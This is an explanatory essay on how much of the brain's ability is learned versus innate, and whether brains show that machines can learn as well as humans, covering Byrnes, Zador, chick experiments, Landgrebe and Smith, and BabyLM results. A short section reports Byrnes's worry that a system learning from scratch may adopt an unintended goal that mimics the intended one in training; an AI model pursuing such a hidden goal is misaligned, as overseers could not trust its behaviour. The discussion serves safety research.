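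Many of the proposed corrections to the temporal-difference account are also machine learning algorithms. Engineers were using distributional learning before anyone looked for it in dopamine neurons, and they also train systems to choose actions directly, as Coddington and his colleagues think mice do. So even if temporal-difference learning turns out to be the wrong description, its replacement may also be a machine learning algorithm.

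## How much of the brain's ability is learned

In the standard account of the cerebellum, learning adjusts one layer of synapses and leaves the earlier wiring unchanged. So even a part of the brain with a well-supported learning algorithm depends on structure it did not learn. Machine learning doesn't require a blank slate, as Samuel's checkers program showed, and no learner can start as one. Researchers who agree that brains learn still disagree about how much a brain can do before learning anything.

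### Why a learner can't be a blank slate

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, uses a simple puzzle. What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10. But the formula

$$2x + \tfrac43(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $x$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it then gives 42. The four numbers fit both rules equally well, so a learner that answers 10 must already favour simple rules. It might have picked up that preference from earlier data, but then it needed some other preference to learn from those.

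Besides a preference, a learner needs the innate rules, wiring plan and learning speeds that Byrnes allows for. It also needs training signals, such as rewards, from outside the learning system. In an animal, genes have to provide most of this.

These ingredients can contain a lot of knowledge about the world without amounting to an ability. If a network layer receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels, has as many outputs as pixels, and connects every output to every pixel, it has about 16.8 million weights. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each output might connect only to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and all the outputs share the same nine weights. This design builds in two facts about the visual world, that nearby points tend to belong together and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. Yet if the nine weights start at random values, the layer's output is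 useless until training improves it.

Byrnes uses the term "learning from scratch" for systems whose outputs at first help no more often than chance and become useful only through learning within a lifetime.

### Byrnes's division of the brain

Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He includes the whole cortex (with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion) and the striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. He excludes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which are active and useful from birth, though they can still change with experience, as the circuit that counts a mouse's fights does. He first estimated the share at 96%, but lowered it in 2024 after deciding he had included too much.

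The volume of a brain region doesn't measure how much it contributes to what an animal can do. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run. The detecting circuit takes up very little space, but it may save the mouse's life before its cortex has learned anything useful. Rats can also get around reasonably well after surgeons have removed their entire cortex. As Byrnes recalls the research in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), these rats can swim to a platform they can see, but not to one hidden just under the water, which they would have to locate from distant landmarks.

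### How good his evidence is

Byrnes gets most of his confidence from how well the hypothesis fits everything else he knows about the brain. For years he has assumed it is true and tried to use it to explain facts from neuroscience and psychology. He expected a false assumption to lead to dead ends quickly, but he kept finding explanations he thought were elegant. This is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it gives other people little reason to agree. Byrnes himself judges which explanations are good, and when an ability turns out to be unlearned, he can usually assign it to the brainstem. The method would be more convincing if it had led him to predict a surprising experimental result.

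Newborns offer a more direct test. If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, other parts of the brain must control whatever useful things a newborn does. Byrnes quotes a 2023 paper in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph claim that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. That fits his hypothesis well, but he warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns who stick out their tongues at an adult doing the same are imitating him, because newborns also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Abilities seen at three months may already be learned, since an infant has by then had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

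Even if the cortex does not control a newborn's movements, its sensory areas could already contain useful structure. A reader who replied to Byrnes's post pointed out that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes can answer that learning may start before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes work, and he suggests they could serve as artificial training data. This answer is plausible, but it means that useful structure in the cortex at birth would refute the hypothesis only if it develops even without such activity.

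The argument from cortical uniformity starts from the idea that every area of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Adults use the cortex for vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, so something other than the algorithm must explain these different abilities. Learning from different inputs would explain them. Engineers can likewise train the same type of artificial network to produce text, images or robot movements. An experiment on ferrets supports this argument. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that after they rerouted signals from the eyes into the hearing pathway of newborn ferrets, the animals later responded to those signals as sights, not sounds.

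But cortical areas also differ in their layers, cells and connections, and researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Byrnes compares them to different settings of a single algorithm. Even if he is right, two areas could run the same algorithm from different inherited starting points, and one of them could be useful before it learns anything. The ferret experiment shows that an area's inputs can strongly influence what it becomes, but it doesn't show that the area was useless beforehand.

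Byrnes's most specific argument is based on random wiring in the cerebellum. An adult has about 50 billion cerebellar granule cells, each of which combines a few incoming signals, and Byrnes argues that chance determines which nearby signals each cell receives. If each cell takes 4 of the 30 signals within reach, there are 27,405 possible combinations, and specifying one takes about 15 bits. Doing so for every cell would take about $7\times10^{11}$ bits, over 100 times as much as the human genome can hold. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement, and their wiring differs even between genetically identical animals.

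If the wiring is random, a given fibre carries a different combination of signals in each animal. A cell that receives thousands of these fibres can't inherit the right weights for them, so it has to learn those weights. But the cell could inherit a sensible response to something that doesn't depend on the exact wiring, such as how many fibres are active at once.

The argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex. The reader who raised the point about edges also objected that neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer respond to similar things, so even if the next cells connected to that layer at random, they would receive an orderly signal that evolution could exploit.

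### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that genes encode most animal behaviour and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

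He also gives an evolutionary reason. A species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, if the adults are equally good, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, as it can when surroundings change quickly. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

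Yet genes can't specify a large brain connection by connection. Zador assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Naming one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes about 37 bits, so the full list would take

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

The human genome has about $3\times10^9$ nucleotides, each of which can hold 2 bits, so it can hold about $6\times10^9$ bits. The list of the brain's connections is therefore about 600,000 times too long to fit, which is less than the factor of a million that Zador states. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons with about 7,000 synapses, and a list of their targets takes only about 58,000 bits, which fits in its genome.

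A mammal's genes must encode compact rules for wiring the brain, a limit that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He thinks this limit may be useful, because short rules are more likely to work in new situations than a long list of special cases. Some amphibians and fish have much larger genomes than ours, which suggests that ours could have grown if a larger one had helped.

The calculation rules out a complete inherited wiring diagram, but it doesn't show how much of the brain learns from scratch. A short rule can produce either an elaborate circuit that works at birth or a large network with random weights.

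Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. Many of Zador's examples, such as a mouse's reaction to a looming shape, could depend on the brainstem. Most of what most animals do could be innate even if most of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. Zador's example of the rat's hippocampus also fits Byrnes's view. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore, but the map's contents depend on where they are. We would expect an innate learning algorithm to produce this inherited tendency to make maps.

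Zador thinks that innate circuits in the cortex give primates a head start in recognising faces, and cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches in the cortex. The early preference might come from elsewhere in the brain.

### Innate modules and core knowledge

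Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker go further than Zador, holding that the mind contains many innate modules, each specialised for a problem our ancestors faced. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues for a smaller set of abilities, called core knowledge, concerning objects, number, space and other people. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) notes that even very isolated cultures share these abilities, which appear too early in life to depend on language. This is good evidence that children don't learn them from what adults say, but weaker evidence that they don't learn them from experience, because babies everywhere see solid objects that don't vanish.

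A module can itself learn. The indigo bunting, a North American songbird, migrates at night. In the 1970s Stephen Emlen raised young buntings under a planetarium sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and they later flew as if Betelgeuse marked north. They had inherited a way of finding the centre of the sky's rotation rather than a picture of the sky. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) discusses whether such a bird gains a new concept or only tunes one it already had. In either case, the bird combines an innate specialisation with machine learning in the broad sense.

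Brenden Lake and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in 2017. They argued that people learn quickly because they have "start-up software" from early in life, meaning an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. In their example, a DeepMind system had trained on the video game *Frostbite* for about 924 hours of play, while the human player had practised for about two. But an adult brings decades of experience to a new game as well as inherited abilities, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The argument Lake's group made didn't depend on this, because they held that a machine should have such knowledge before it starts a new task, wherever the knowledge came from.

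*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this knowledge a network could learn from a child's view of the world. The network trained on 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, from cameras worn by 34 young children. It received one frame and a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the second frame, which it could do well only by learning how things move.

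The researchers then tested the network by changing its input. When they shifted one small patch of a cup, for example, the network predicted that the rest of the cup would move too, which revealed where the cup ended. The network identified which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand moves objects. Training on 132 hours of data from a single child worked about as well on most tasks.

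This is a good reason to doubt that babies need innate concepts of depth or objects. But Aw and colleagues wrote by hand the procedures for querying the network, and they accept that a brain would need something equivalent, possibly inherited. They call their position architectural nativism, the view that the learning system and these procedures are innate while the content is learned. They did not test object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists.

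### Evolution as pretraining

Engineers often pretrain a network on one large task and then train it further on another, so that the second round of training doesn't start from random weights. Some researchers think evolution did something similar for the cortex. Byrnes rejects this view because a pretrained cortex could do useful things before it learned anything, and he thinks the real cortex can't. Both sides think the cortex runs a learning algorithm, and they disagree only about the state from which learning starts.

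With its slope and intercept at zero, the line-fitter has a loss of 65 on the three points. If it inherited a slope of 2 instead, its loss would be 1 before any training. The learning rule would be the same, but it would have much less left to learn. The inherited slope would be a handicap if the line sloped the other way. If the three targets were $-2$, $-5$ and $-6$, the inherited slope would give a loss of 241, while starting from zero would still give 65.

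The genomic bottleneck limits the comparison, because an animal can't inherit $10^{14}$ synaptic strengths the way an engineer can copy every weight of a pretrained network. Zador therefore describes two nested processes, in which evolution slowly shapes the rules for wiring and learning, and each animal then learns by those rules. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both evolution and its own learning.

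### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Newly hatched chicks are useful for testing these views because they can walk on their first day, and experimenters can control everything they see. Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber with a single virtual object (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, 2024). Chicks become attached to such an object and try to stay near it.

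In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days without seeing one thing pass behind another. The object then moved behind one of two screens. In the first minute, all eight spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight succeeded.

The second experiment gave four chicks evidence against object permanence. When an object went behind one of two screens, it always reappeared from behind the other. Four other chicks always saw it reappear from behind the same screen. Each chick saw thousands of these events. In the tests, all eight went to the screen where the object had disappeared, including the four that had only seen it reappear from the other one. Four chicks per group is a small sample, but the preference was statistically significant in each chick.

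These chicks did not learn object permanence by watching objects disappear and return after they hatched. Wood and colleagues suggest that retinal waves train the visual system before hatching, since a wave is a connected patch of activity that moves smoothly, much like an object. A critical period might then close and protect what the chick has learned. In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes offers another possibility as a hunch. The brainstem might keep a map of things worth approaching and move each entry along with the motion the chick sees. When an object disappears behind a screen, its entry stays there. Such a circuit would not learn, so it would not change however often the chick saw objects teleport.

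The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. However, Wood and colleagues also report that chicks raised with objects that jump about in full view develop impaired object permanence. This is evidence against a circuit that experience can't alter, although Byrnes allows for some adjustable quantities in the circuit. Silencing the chick's midbrain and forebrain in turn would be a better test.

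In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained networks on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, with simulation settings based on recordings from chicks. The networks learned similar representations for images that occurred close together in time. Their early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, as in newborn visual systems. Neither happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

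So structure that exists at birth may still be learned. But Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role, because genes are largely responsible for the waves and for the system that learns from them. They show that learning could produce this structure, but not that it does so in animals.

Chicks also learn a great deal after hatching. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) analysed 35 chicks that had each seen one object from a narrow range of angles for a week. The chicks could recognise it from 11 new ranges. Networks that started with random weights learned to do the same from simulated images of the chambers. What chicks see also affects their learning. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of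 Objects*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them.

### What Byrnes infers for AI safety

Byrnes cares about learning from scratch mainly because of what it implies for giving an AI system a goal. Samuel could hard-code his checkers program's preference for having more pieces because he had defined the number of pieces and knew where the program stored it. Suppose a programmer wants a system to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. If the system learned from scratch, its concept of Alzheimer's is somewhere in a huge structure of learned quantities that nobody labelled. Early in training, the concept may not exist yet. So the programmer can't simply write a line of code that makes curing the disease the goal.

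A similar difficulty limited evolution. A desire to have many descendants would have been useful, but genes can't attach a desire to a concept whose location in the brain depends on what each person learns. Byrnes thinks genes influence our motives less directly, through the hypothalamus and brainstem.

One response is to inspect the trained system and find the concept. Byrnes supports this research but doubts that it will be enough. A system may contain millions of learned items, some very hard to describe, and they would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept stopping to check them might also fall behind a less careful competitor.

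His inference applies to any AI system that learns its concepts from scratch, as current language models do, so it doesn't depend on his being right about the brain. It also leaves open whether engineers can instil a goal indirectly, through rewards, examples or written instructions. They would then find it hard to tell whether the system has adopted the intended goal or another one that led to the same behaviour in training.

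## Whether the brain shows that machines can learn as well as humans

Byrnes's worry about goals assumes that people could build a machine that learns as the brain does. The usual reason for thinking so is that brains already manage it. Written out in full, this argument from the brain has four premises:

1. A physical brain does the learning in humans.
2. What matters for learning in that brain is an algorithm in the broad sense, a procedure that uses experience to improve performance.
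3. A computer could run that algorithm at a cost people could afford.
4. People can find that algorithm, or another one as good.

If all four are true, people can build machines that learn as well as humans do. The first three support only the weaker conclusion that such machines are possible in principle, because all three could be true even if nobody ever found the algorithm.

### Turing's child machine

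The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. Turing (1950) wanted to program a computer to pass as human in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need about $10^9$ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate the job would take sixty people about fifty years, if none of their work was discarded. To save labour, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

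Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. That hope is the fourth premise. He did not claim to have shown this, and admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He expected people to find a good child machine by building one, seeing how well it learned, changing it and trying again. This is like evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

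Sutskever makes the argument more confidently. In his Toronto speech, which Kalvapalle (2025) dates to 6 June 2025, he called the comparison between biological and digital computers the "one sentence summary" of why AI will match us. The Decoder reports that he expected AI to do everything people can do in three, five or maybe ten years. The comparison can't support any such timetable, since we can't infer from it how long the fourth premise will take to come true.

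That November, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how to train machines to learn as people do. Sutskever answered that there is probably a way, because the example of people is "a proof that it can be done". He added that he had opinions about the method but couldn't discuss them freely.

### Whether a brain is enough

Someone who thinks an immaterial soul does part of our learning will reject the first premise. The evidence is against this view, at least for simple learning, because mice stop learning to blink at a signal when experimenters reduce the activity of their climbing fibres.

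A more common objection is that the brain doesn't learn alone. Supporters of embodied cognition stress that people learn by using their bodies to act in the world. A baby, for example, finds out which things are heavy by trying to lift them. Turing foresaw this objection. His machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fetch coal. He thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, got an education through other kinds of communication.

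Keller's case is weaker evidence than Turing suggested. She could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and afterwards she could still walk around, handle objects and feel her teacher spelling words into her hand. Her case shows that education doesn't require sight or hearing, but not that a learner can do without a body. Still, if learning requires a body, engineers can connect a computer to cameras and limbs, or simulate a body for it. The embodiment objection is therefore mostly about what experience a learner needs. Turing was undecided and suggested trying two approaches, one starting with an abstract activity like chess and the other giving a machine the best available sense organs and teaching it English.

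### What the algorithm has to include

The second premise may require more than a rule for changing synapses. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. He could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions help to supply a value function, the estimate of future reward that temporal-difference learning uses, and that evolution hard-coded their role. This is weak evidence about learning, because it is a single case recalled from memory and it concerns decisions. But if he is right, a machine with our learning rule and none of our inherited signals might learn badly. Counting those signals as part of the algorithm would save the second premise, but people would then have more to discover.

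The same applies to inherited knowledge. Sutskever thinks evolution helped us a lot with vision, hearing and movement. He doubts that it did so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent, and concludes from our skill at learning them that "people might have just better machine learning, period". He is using "machine learning" in the broad sense here. His inference is reasonable but limited. Programming is too recent for people to have evolved a talent for it, but they may learn it with inherited abilities that evolved for something else, just as they use their visual system to read.

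### What it would cost to run

Turing thought the third premise would be easy to satisfy. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits, and he favoured the lower end. He also noted that the computer parts corresponding to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

Modern estimates usually count operations instead. The lifetime anchor, for instance, is $10^{24}$ operations. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, so by this estimate a human upbringing takes only about three times as much computation.

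However, the brain's rate of computation is very uncertain. Sutskever said one possible obstacle is that neurons may compute more than we think. If they do a thousand times more, the total rises to $10^{27}$, which would make the machine much more expensive but not impossible. The machine could also need less computation than a count of neural activity suggests, because it only has to run the algorithm, and much of what happens in a neuron may serve other purposes, such as keeping the cell alive.

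### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that any computer could do the job, however powerful. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* roughly as follows:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
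3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and which nobody can model by averaging over time and space without losing information.

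William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, rejects step 3. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which means also using the same method. Most AI researchers only want to simulate human abilities. A machine doesn't have to match any particular person either, because people vary and it only has to fall somewhere in the human range.

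He also thinks that step 4 confuses what nobody knows how to do with what nobody could do. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof. They write that "any existing form of mathematics" will fail, and they rule out a sufficiently new kind by citing the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes those systems as algorithmic. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues do offer a theorem, but it concerns obtaining a human-like system from data.)

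Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they argue that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This sounds like a point about chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly, though Rapaport takes it to be about how long a computation would take. One example of chaos is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. If one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about 20 steps neither can be used to predict the other. Yet in the long run about a third of the numbers in each sequence are below 0.25, so the second sequence still imitates the general behaviour of the first very well. In the same way, a machine could learn as well as a particular woman without predicting what she will say.

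People can program a learner whose behaviour depends on a long history, because they only have to program the rule by which it learns. The line-fitter runs on any laptop, and its predictions depend on every point it has been given. Landgrebe and Smith would therefore need more than the brain's dependence on its whole history to argue that averages are informative for this rule but not for a brain.

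Rapaport's most useful objection is that they demand perfection. They say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. But people manage in those surroundings with incomplete knowledge, even though they sometimes make mistakes, such as crashing their cars. Rapaport compares the argument to proving that no ladder can reach the moon and overlooking rockets.

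They were also too pessimistic about data, thinking it impossible even to begin collecting enough to train a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could arguably already respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying.

### Finding the algorithm

That leaves the fourth premise. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that engineers don't have to design most of the brain's complexity, because the brain acquires it by learning. Byrnes is answering the many people who think that a machine that works like the brain must be centuries away because the brain is so complicated. Individual units in a trained image network respond to a bewildering variety of patterns, and nobody designed those responses. People designed the learning procedure, gradient descent and a few other things, which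 is much simpler.

Byrnes expects the brain's learning algorithms to be simple too, because they have to rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. People invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors had to deal with. He can imagine a learner with simple, general principles eventually doing that, but not one made of countless special-purpose mechanisms.

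He accepts that the large-scale wiring might be complicated, since a 2016 study distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. But engineers could copy the wiring from neuroscientists' findings, and they might not need to copy all of it. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and some people without a cerebellum live independently and keep a job.

This is a good reason not to infer from the brain's complexity that machines will take a long time to learn as well as humans. It is a much weaker reason to expect success soon, because a simple algorithm can be hard to find. Researchers were building artificial neural networks by the late 1950s, but backpropagation, which takes four short steps in the two-weight chain, became popular only after 1986. There are about $10^{301}$ possible programs of 1,000 bits, the length of a couple of lines of text, and people need good clues to search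 among so many. Brains provide some, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether the cortex computes anything like a gradient, so the clues are hard to interpret.

The argument from simplicity also applies to only part of the problem. Byrnes divides the problem into understanding the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, understanding the rest (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem), and building and training the system. He says the first part alone might take five, twenty, or a hundred years, and that nobody can rule out any of these. He would prefer researchers to stop looking for the algorithms until safety work has made much more progress.

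People could also satisfy the fourth premise with a different algorithm that is just as good. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we still don't understand feathers but we can fly. Allowing other algorithms gives engineers more ways to succeed, but the brain is an existence proof only for the algorithm it runs and is no evidence for any other.

### What the label adds

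Calling the brain's procedure "machine learning" adds nothing to the argument. Michie's matchboxes also do machine learning in the broad sense, and no one concludes that adding more matchboxes would let them learn language. The label places the brain's procedure in a very large class without identifying which member it is or how to find it.

The term can also make a bad argument look good. The argument says that brains do machine learning and learn at a human level, so machine learning can reach a human level. It then says that today's AI systems use machine learning, so today's methods will reach that level too. This doesn't follow, because the first step uses "machine learning" in the broad sense and the second uses it in the narrow sense.

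The same mistake is easier to see with sorting. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, can put a million names in alphabetical order with about 20 million comparisons. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring names that are in the wrong order, can take about 500 billion. Both are ways of sorting, but the fact that merge sort can do it in 20 million comparisons doesn't mean that bubble sort can.

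Sutskever avoids this mistake. He told Patel that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything.

People who argue that backpropagation cannot be enough because brains do not use it make the reverse mistake. Merge sort doesn't work by swapping neighbours, but a program that swaps neighbours can still sort a list. Like Fodor, these critics need a further reason to think that backpropagation falls short, and even then their conclusion would apply only to that method. If the brain uses a different method, a computer might be able to run it.

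So it makes sense to ask where present systems learn less well than people. Such gaps can be evidence about the narrow methods, but not against the claim that brains do machine learning in the broad sense, since the brain learns better in each case.

### Words heard and words read

The best-known gap between children and language models is in how much language they need. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions of words, and one trillion is at least 25,000 times as many as a three-year-old has heard. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, since children can acquire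 language from fewer than 100 million words.

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) quotes a figure of about 350 million for the words an average person has met by college age, but warns that comparing this with the number a model has met may mislead. People also learn from the surroundings in which they meet words. A child who hears "cup" can often see one, whereas a language model gets only the text. A large model, in turn, learns things that no child does, including chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages. Sutskever took account of this when he said that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the same mistakes.

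The claim that people learn to drive in about ten hours, which Sutskever attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, also needs care. Those ten hours cover only what a learner driver has to add to what they have already learned. By seventeen, a person has spent roughly 100,000 hours awake, most of them seeing things move. Sutskever believes that he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five.

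Children also seem to get better at learning words as they go, and language models do not. A burst of new words is not enough to show this, because steady learning can produce one too. If a child has to hear each word 100 times and hears each one 10 times a month, she will know none of them for nine months and then learn them all in the tenth. The researchers therefore modelled how fast children accumulate evidence for words as well as how many words they know. The accumulation sped up in children but not in language models, even those trained on speech addressed to children.

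They suggest that children get better at learning from what they hear, which could help explain the gap in data. If so, training a model on the same words a child hears will not be enough. The training method would have to change so that what the model has already learned makes the next word easier to learn.

### Models trained on child-sized data

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well engineers can train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. In the 2025 round, entrants could use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A child takes between ten months and eight years to hear 10 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that they also limited training to about ten passes through the text on average, because dozens or hundreds of repetitions would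 be implausible for a child.

Models can learn a good deal of grammar under these conditions. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the first round, concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet by mechanisms that people might plausibly use.

Other abilities are much harder for models to learn. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models from the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. The table gives the range of their scores on three of the nine measures.

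| Task | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the grammatical sentence from a pair | 67 to 73 | 50 |
| Keep track of objects as they move | 17 to 29 | About 20 |
| Judge everyday physical actions | 36 to 41 | 37.5 |

(The figure of 20 assumes five possible answers, as in the 2025 version of the task.) An autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University developed the leading model, which scored 42.25 overall. This average includes measures such as how well a model's predictions explain people's reading times, on which a score of 5 can be meaningful, so it isn't the percentage of English that the model understood.

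These results are evidence against current methods for learning from small amounts of text. They are weaker evidence against the narrow sense, because better methods can still use deep networks and backpropagation. The most effective entries in 2025 changed the network's design or its training objective. Many others put the text in a helpful order, which was less effective. The network that Aw and colleagues trained on a few months of children's video learned a lot about depth and moving objects, so the gap may be smaller for vision than for language.

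Perhaps models need to see what the words are about. The 2025 competition had a track for models trained on both text and captioned images, but these remained difficult to train, and in 2024 no such entry had beaten the organisers' baseline models. This counts only a little against the embodiment objection, because the objects in a captioned photograph don't move or respond when someone pushes them.

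The organisers also considered testing models on some tasks with a prompt alone, without worked examples, instead of first training them further on each task. They decided against it because models trained on so little data don't reliably develop GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt. They cite research from 2022 in which the circuits this ability requires appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). So a language model needs a great deal of data before it can learn quickly from a few examples, whereas a four-year-old can learn a new game from a few examples after hearing perhaps a hundredth as many words.

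### Learning from a grade

People also seem to need less feedback. Turing pointed out that the amount of information a learner gets from rewards and punishments can't exceed the number it receives. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong answer, would be hit many times before learning it. He concluded that a teacher needs another way to communicate, such as language.

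Sutskever described a similar bottleneck in how developers trained models to reason in 2025. A model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution before it gets a grade, and the training applies that grade to every step. If the grade is pass or fail, the whole attempt yields at most one bit of information. A chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. Learner drivers can also sense how badly they are doing. Sutskever attributes this ability to a robust value function.

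But value functions are an old tool of machine learning. Samuel's checkers program had one, and so does every temporal-difference learner. Sutskever thinks that training without one can reach the same results more slowly, and he expects developers to use value functions more. So this gap came from developers' choices at the time, and they could close it with methods that are still machine learning in the narrow sense.

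### Learning after release

Sutskever argued that humans are not artificial general intelligences (AGIs) in the usual sense of systems that can already do everything, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and "rely on continual learning". He suggested that developers should aim for something like a very able fifteen-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Language models typically have fixed weights after release, so they retain what they learn from a prompt only while that text remains in their context.

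One reason is that new learning can damage old learning. If the line-fitter starts from zero and trains on the point $(1,2)$ alone until it is right, it ends with $w=b=1$. If it then trains on $(2,5)$ alone, it moves to $w=1.8$, $b=1.4$. It now correctly predicts 5 at $x=2$, but at $x=1$ it predicts 3.2 instead of 2. A line with $w=3$ and $b=-1$ fits both points, and the same rule will find it if training alternates between them, so the error at $x=1$ came from training only on the second point.

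Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where training on one kind of relation can worsen ordinary language abilities. In their final stage, they trained a model on new targets while penalising changes in its predictions on ordinary text. In both runs, this beat plain further training, though it raised the overall score only from 42.02 to 42.25.

Brains also forget, but someone who learns Portuguese doesn't usually forget arithmetic. Losing old skills while learning new ones is a weakness of gradient descent on whatever data arrives next. It isn't a limit on machines in general, or even on machines that learn by adjusting weights, because Samuel's program adjusted its weights during games in the 1950s. Machines might even have an advantage, since, as Patel pointed out, copies of one model could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people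 can't do.

### Unfamiliar environments and LeCun's objection

A learner may also face a situation nobody prepared it for. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

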